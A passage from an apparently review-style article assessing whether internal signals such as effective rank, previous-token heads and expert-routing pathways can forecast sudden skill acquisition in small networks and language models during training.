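| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not given |

The most sensitive rule gives the longest warning but goes off in almost every run. With the main rule, the alarm came in time in four of the five grokking runs and too late in the fifth. Counting the six false alarms, 4 of 11 alarms (36%) were right, which is not much more than the 29% of all runs that grokked.

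The median lead is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. This median excludes the late alarm, and including it lowers the median to 574 steps. On another set of random starts, with five runs that grokked and eleven that did not, the main rule produced no alarms.

Wang and colleagues also report a score of 0.93 for how well the residual ranks grokking runs above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This looks much better than the results in the table. A detector that catches 40% of grokking runs while giving false alarms in 25% of the others can't score above 0.85. The ranking score does not depend on whether the alarm comes in time, which may explain the difference.

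The runs that did not grok are a weak control. Judging by the number of runs at each setting, they probably had lower weight decay than the runs that did, so an observer who knew the settings could have separated the two groups before training began. Some of them might also have grokked later. Wang and colleagues mention runs without weight decay that took more than 500,000 steps to generalise, so an apparent false alarm at step 6,000 could be a correct alarm raised very early.

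This signal needs only the network's outputs on training examples. The same method gave no alarms when Wang and colleagues applied it to hidden states, but they suspect this is because they designed it for single numbers rather than long vectors. They also tried halving the learning rate when the alarm went off. This did not reliably speed up grokking, and one of ten runs failed to grok, whereas none failed when they halved the rate at a fixed or random time.

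### Freezing a layer during the collapse

Halving the learning rate at an alarm changes how training continues, but testing whether the signal matters requires changing the signal itself. When Gopalani and Hu strengthened or weakened attention to the correct inputs, the plateau became shorter or longer, respectively. Kazanskii and Xu penalised dimension or changed movement off the main training path, and their results varied more with the architecture or task.

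Billa attempted a causal test of the early collapse in effective rank. In the smallest network, which has two layers, one layer stayed frozen for the first 1,000 steps and then trained normally. If the collapse spreads from the output layer downwards and prepares the network for each task, freezing the output layer should do more harm. These are the acquisition steps at the highest difficulty level:

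| Task | No freezing | Output layer frozen | Input layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 800 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| Sorting | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Modular arithmetic | 16,000 | 16,500 | 18,500 |
| Addition | 19,500 | 33,500 | 11,500 |
| Multiplication | Never | 84,000 | Never |

The result for addition fits the prediction well, but modular arithmetic shows the opposite pattern. The network also learned multiplication only when its output layer had been frozen, which is hard to explain if freezing that layer disrupts necessary preparation.

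With a different random start, freezing either layer delayed addition, and a six-layer network showed no consistent difference between layers. Chance could produce changes this large, since two ordinary runs of the smallest network learned three-digit addition 12,000 steps apart. Billa concludes that the experiment provides no reliable causal evidence for the top-down pattern. Even a consistent delay would have been hard to interpret, because freezing a layer prevents all its learning, not just the collapse.

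### Injecting the right and wrong structure

A more specific intervention is to tell the network which examples should have similar hidden states. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, did this with a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. Howe divided the training examples into groups and added a second loss that pulls the members of each group together. For example i, this contrastive loss is

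−(average over partners q) of ln [exp(zᵢ · z_q / τ) / Σ over a ≠ i of exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ)]

where the partners are the other members of its group, z is a shortened version of the hidden state, scaled to length 1, and τ is 0.1. The loss is low when an example's vector points in nearly the same direction as its partners' vectors and away from all the others.

Howe kept the form of the loss the same and changed only the groups. The true structure groups examples with the same value of a + b modulo 97, which share an answer. The "sibling" structure uses a − b instead, which gives the wrong groups for addition, but a network can represent them with the same waves. The random structure has groups of the same sizes as the true ones but no pattern.

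A follow-up, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026), added two more structures. One groups examples by the approximate size of a and b. The network can learn this grouping but can't easily express it with waves. The other only pairs a + b with b + a, so it requires no knowledge of the answers. The table shows how many runs generalised within 50,000 steps.

| Structure in the second loss | Runs that generalised |
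|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 |
| True: same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Sibling: same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| Similar sizes of a and b | 1 of 15 |
| Only a + b paired with b + a | 15 of 15 |

The difference between the true and random groups is far too large to be chance, so the content of the structure matters, not just the extra loss. The random groups alone would leave some doubt, because a network can only memorise them. At the strongest setting, they delayed learning of the training set to between 10,000 and 15,000 steps. But the groups based on size follow a learnable rule, and they blocked generalisation almost as completely. Howe concludes that the imposed structure must be compatible with the features the finished circuit uses.

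It is less clear whether the first study is right that the ordinary delay is simply the time needed to form this structure. Adding the true structure made success less likely, since all ten ordinary runs generalised. Compared with ordinary training from the same random start, the median run was only 1.25 times faster at the strongest setting, and it was slower at the weaker settings. Howe traced the failures to growth in the weights. With the total weight norm held at 45, all ten runs with the true structure generalised, with a median speed-up of 8.6-fold.

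The follow-up showed that ordinary training was just as fast at the best norm, so the speed came from controlling the weights. The structure still made the choice of norm less important. Above the best value, raising the norm by 10 made ordinary training about 31 times slower, but made training with the true structure only 1.22 times slower.

The pairs of a + b and b + a give better evidence that early structure can shorten the delay. They made training 2.7 times faster at the median, even though the weight norm peaked at about 103 instead of 57, and a higher norm normally slows grokking. The speed-up was largest when the true structure was used only for the first 2,000 steps, at 2.7-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for steps 2,000 to 4,000 and 1.25-fold for the whole run.

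A property that helps when researchers impose it may not be necessary in ordinary training. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* concludes that networks can generalise without the tight clustering of hidden states by answer that the contrastive loss encourages.

The first study also tracked internal signals, and Howe cites the first version of Sivasankar's paper as support for the idea that structure comes first. In all 51 runs that generalised, either the clustering of hidden states or the concentration of the embedding on its eight strongest frequencies crossed a low threshold (0.45 for concentration) before test accuracy reached 95%. Howe also reports that no run passed a concentration of 0.8 without generalising. One stalled run ended at 0.54 with a test accuracy of 28%, so it would have set off an alarm at 0.45 without generalising in the available time. A threshold of 0.8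 avoids that false alarm but would leave little warning, because test accuracy jumps as concentration completes its rise.

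## Evidence from language models

Language models trained on ordinary text go through an early collapse and recovery much like the one in Billa's small networks. They also acquire some skills abruptly. The evidence that the collapse and recovery predict these skills is weak. The clearest example of an internal signal appearing before a skill in a language model comes from a circuit that researchers already understood.

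### Three phases of pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed effective rank through this stage. They used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. At each checkpoint, they fed the model 15,000 passages of web text and computed RankMe from the last-layer hidden states of the passages' final tokens.

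The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank fell, rose and fell again:

| Phase | Effective rank | What happens over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Drops rapidly | The learning rate is still rising from near zero |
| Expansion | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions come to match the statistics of short phrases |
| Compression | Declines | Accuracy on factual questions rises sharply |

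To measure the influence of short phrases, Li and colleagues compared each model with a simple counting method. The method finds the longest run of preceding words that also occurs in the training text, then predicts the word that usually followed it there. The models' agreement with this method grew during the expansion phase, peaked near its end, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, jumped at about the time of the peak. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved throughout both phases.

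These results link broad geometric phases to broad abilities only by their timing. Li and colleagues did not test whether a change in geometry comes before a given skill, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational. The turn from expansion to compression would also be hard to use as a warning sign, because the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model expanded and compressed again later in training.

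They reproduced all three phases in a small linear model under two conditions: some tokens had to be much more common than others, and the hidden states had to have fewer dimensions than there were tokens in the vocabulary. The model separated the common tokens first. It then had no spare dimensions for the rare ones and reused its strongest directions, which lowered effective rank. When either condition was missing, the representations expanded and levelled off. This mechanism can't fully explain the early collapse, since Billa's small networks also collapse even though they have more dimensions (at least 128) than characters (41).

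Gopalani and Hu saw the early collapse using a different measurement. They gave Pythia models 100 science questions, let them generate eight tokens for each, and compared the hidden states within each answer. Average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many of the answers were a single repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, similarity was 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and had fallen to 0.43 by step 600. The collapse therefore ends very early in pretraining, long before most of the abilities a developer would want to forecast appear.

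### A lead of 49,000 steps on one task

Billa tested directly whether internal signals lead, changing before a skill appears, in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. On seven sets of prompts, including grammar, arithmetic and factual recall, RankMe fell by 50 to 90% and reached its minimum between training steps 32 and 256. Billa found no lead on any of the seven sets, and had expected this, reasoning that a lead is visible only when a task is hard for the model's size.

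Billa dated the skills in Pythia by log-probability instead of accuracy. In the larger networks trained on exact tasks, switching to the midpoint of log-probability removed most of the leads. A missing lead on Pythia could therefore reflect the criterion as well as the ease of the tasks.

Billa then screened seven more benchmarks for a skill that appears late and chose logical deduction, in which the model has to work out the order of several objects from clues. These are the results for the two larger models:

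| | 410 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest RankMe | 6.8, at step 32 | 7.8, at step 32 |
| Recovery | By step 1,000 | By step 1,000 |
| Accuracy | Peaks at 28% at step 100,000, then falls to 4% | 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000, 50% at step 143,000 |

The reported lead of about 49,000 steps runs from the recovery at step 1,000 to step 50,000, when the larger model was right 24% of the time. Billa's rule for the small networks requires 50% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row. The larger model reached 50% only at the end of training, so by that rule it had not yet acquired the skill. Its accuracy also rose over more than 90,000 steps, so choosing any single step as the point when the skill emerged is somewhat arbitrary.

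This benchmark has versions with three, five and seven objects, each with as many answer options as objects, so guessing would be right 33%, 20% or 14% of the time. Billa does not give a chance level for the prompts in the test, but with five options, 24% would be barely better than guessing. Accuracy of 0% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model was not yet giving answers in the expected form. Some of the rise to 24% could therefore come from learning the form of an answer rather than how to deduce one.

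The smaller model is the most informative comparison because its hidden states collapsed at the same step, reached a similar minimum, and recovered just as quickly. If the threshold for acquiring the skill is 50%, the collapse was a false alarm in that model. Both models acquired the skill if the threshold is 24%, but that may be close to chance. Either way, the collapse could not have shown an observer at step 1,000 which model would end at 50% and which at 4%.

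Billa also proposes, with good evidence, that small models are a guide to the geometry of larger ones. The ranking of the seven prompt sets by RankMe was identical in the two smaller models and nearly identical in the largest, with a rank correlation above 0.92 at 71 of 72 checkpoints. But random web text had the highest RankMe and arithmetic one of the lowest, so the ranking may largely reflect how varied the prompts are. The similar floors for logical deduction show that two models can have similar geometry but differ greatly in skill.

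### A circuit that forms before the skill

Howe looked for a more specific signal, the previous-token head that an induction head needs to copy from context. Howe scored the strongest previous-token head at each public checkpoint and compared that score with the model's copying advantage, which is how much its loss drops when a random sequence appears a second time in the same text. The head counted as formed at a score of 0.10, and the skill as acquired at an advantage of 2.

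| Model family | Training tokens so far | Previous-token score | Copying advantage | Skill acquired by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion tokens |

In all three families, at least one checkpoint has the head but not the skill, so the mechanism does precede the behaviour in models trained on ordinary text. The length of the gap is uncertain, because OLMo-2 could have learned to copy at any point in the 20 billion tokens between its two checkpoints. The skill also appears very early, within the first 1% of training in Pythia.

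An attention head that appears early in training would be a more useful signal if it also predicted that the skill would appear early. Howe could not test this on public models because all five Pythia series in the study learned to copy at the same checkpoint. The repeated Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues used might allow such a test for skills whose timing varies more.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random starts. The step at which the previous-token head formed had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the step at which copying emerged. The head formed a median of 975 steps earlier, about 15% of the time to emergence. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe also trained 15 networks that could not learn to copy, because their data contained no repetition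 or because they had only one layer, and none of them triggered a false alarm.

In a second language, knowing the previous token was useful in itself, so the head also formed in all ten networks that could not learn to copy, causing a false alarm in each. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint. This combined alarm came a median of 1,900 steps early. An internal measurement therefore worked best here when combined with a behavioural one.

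The lead was not a fixed number of steps. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size made it about 2.3 times longer. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to emergence, which gives the rule

emergence step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step

If the alarm came at step 10,000, the predicted emergence would be at about step 11,900, with a range from 11,100 to 13,600. In a test at a new learning rate, the skill emerged within the predicted range in all five runs. It is unclear why the alarm comes at about 84% of the number of steps to emergence, or whether that fraction would be the same for another skill or a much larger model.

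Baherwani and colleagues provide causal evidence from Pythia that attention patterns contribute to these skills. For each skill, they took the first checkpoint that had it and the one just before. They ran the earlier model with attention patterns from up to 16 heads of the later one, which recovered most of the difference in the probability of the correct answer. Evidently, the rest of the earlier model could already almost support the skill, and its attention patterns were the limitation, as in Gopalani and Hu's small transformer. The useful patterns and the skill appeared between the same two checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart, so it is unknown which came first.

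### Routes through a mixture of experts

Many language models replace the single MLP in each layer with a set of smaller networks called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) used these choices to study OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind. It defined a training example's pathway as the list of experts that the router weighted most heavily in each layer.

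They computed two measures:

- Pathway distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one example's pathway into another's.
- Pathway consistency is meant to be high when an example uses similar experts in neighbouring layers. (The printed formula gives higher values to less consistent routes, but the results treat higher values as more consistent.)

Pathway distance was low at first, rose as the model learned individual examples, and fell again after the loss on those examples had stopped improving. It fell between examples from the same subject, such as mathematics or code, but showed no steady trend between mathematics examples and code examples. This suggests that related examples increasingly shared pathways.

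The team compared both measures with test accuracy in four subjects, after light fine-tuning so that the model would follow instructions:

| Measure | Correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.93 to −0.98 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.07 to 0.79 |
| Validation loss | −0.58 to 0.55 |

The pathway measures track accuracy far better than the loss does, but a strong correlation is easy to get in this comparison. The study used ten checkpoints, and the correlations include only those after accuracy began its sustained rise. The reported rank correlations are consistent with about four to six checkpoints per subject. With so few points, almost any quantity that changes steadily, including the number of training steps, will correlate strongly with rising accuracy.

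Leaving out the earlier checkpoints also removes the period in which the measures might be seen to change before generalisation improves. Li, Fan and Zhou propose the measures as a way to monitor generalisation without a test set, and the evidence supports using them to track it but not to predict it in advance.

The jumps may partly be a result of the researchers grouping test questions by the checkpoint from which the model kept answering them correctly. Accuracy within such a group has to rise steeply at that checkpoint, even if accuracy on the whole test rises gradually.

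### Sudden gains in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often train a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Plateaus can be severe here, because a model that never succeeds gets no useful signal.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear jump in how well Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote programs in an unfamiliar puzzle language. The model initially failed every problem, even with 128 attempts, and rewarding only complete solutions did not help. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

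A success rate below 1% can still be informative. Each training step included 768 attempts. If the success rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, an ordinary graph would look flat, but the number of successes per 100 steps would rise from about 77 to 384. Counting these successes requires no extra testing, since the training program already checks every attempt.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, explain when such plateaus should occur. They analyse a simplified transformer that must carry out a chain of steps and is rewarded only for the final answer. For example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, solves 33% of five-step problems but only about one in 7,500 forty-step problems. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 95%, the model solves 13% of the forty-step problems,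 and these begin to provide a useful signal.

In the theory, training progresses smoothly when each level of difficulty is only slightly harder than the last, while large gaps between levels produce long plateaus followed by jumps. Huang and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained models on multiplication with different mixtures of digit lengths. Performance on slightly easier problems may therefore predict what comes next better than the flat curve for hard problems does.

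Li and colleagues found that effective rank in an 8-billion-parameter model rose during training on example answers and on human preferences, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. As effective rank fell, the model's answers became more reliable but less varied. Because the decline was steady, it does not indicate when a sudden improvement would occur.

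Developers already use early signals in reinforcement learning to catch failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends watching the randomness of the model's token choices, the spread of its rewards, its distance from the starting model and the size of its gradients. According to the guide, these signals usually show trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down. This helps developers stop a bad run, but it is not evidence that the same signals can forecast a new skill.

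### What a developer could monitor

Most of these measurements take little computing time. The times below for RankMe and probes are Billa's total computing time on one consumer graphics card, divided by the number of checkpoints.

| Signal | Requirement | Cost | Warning before a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability and rare successes, on tasks of graded difficulty | Questions with checkable answers | One evaluation per checkpoint | Often changes before accuracy, but can reflect learning the answer format |
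| Previous-token head plus early copying | A skill with a known circuit | A few extra test sequences per checkpoint | 1,900 steps in Howe's small models |
| RankMe | Example prompts | About 1 minute per Pythia checkpoint | None beyond the early collapse |
| Linear probes | Examples with known answers | About 8 minutes per checkpoint in networks of up to 85 million parameters | Not dated for slow tasks |
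| Expert pathways | A mixture-of-experts model | Almost nothing extra, according to Li, Fan and Zhou | Not shown |

Li and colleagues estimate that RankMe needs about 10,000 samples and that the computation required grows with the square of the hidden state's length. RankMe therefore takes more computation in larger models, but still little compared with training them.

A developer starting today would benefit most from the approach in the first row of the table, with frequent checkpoints and questions that range from easy to currently impossible. Circuit measurements are worth adding for the few skills whose mechanism is known, but for most abilities that raise safety concerns, nobody has identified a circuit to measure.

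Most of the work is in testing whether an alarm is reliable. Howe recommends training several ordinary runs to calibrate the timing, along with runs that cannot learn the skill, and repeating the check whenever the training recipe changes. Repeating it matters because, in Howe's experiments on grokking with handwritten digits, a forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on ordinary runs, but its warning collapsed when an intervention changed how the weights grew. Thresholds fitted to digits also failed on arithmetic, and vice versa.

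Howe did all of this on a single graphics card because the models were tiny. A laboratory usually trains its largest model once and has no copy that is unable to learn the skill. It could calibrate an alarm on small models, but would have only one large run to test whether the thresholds still hold.
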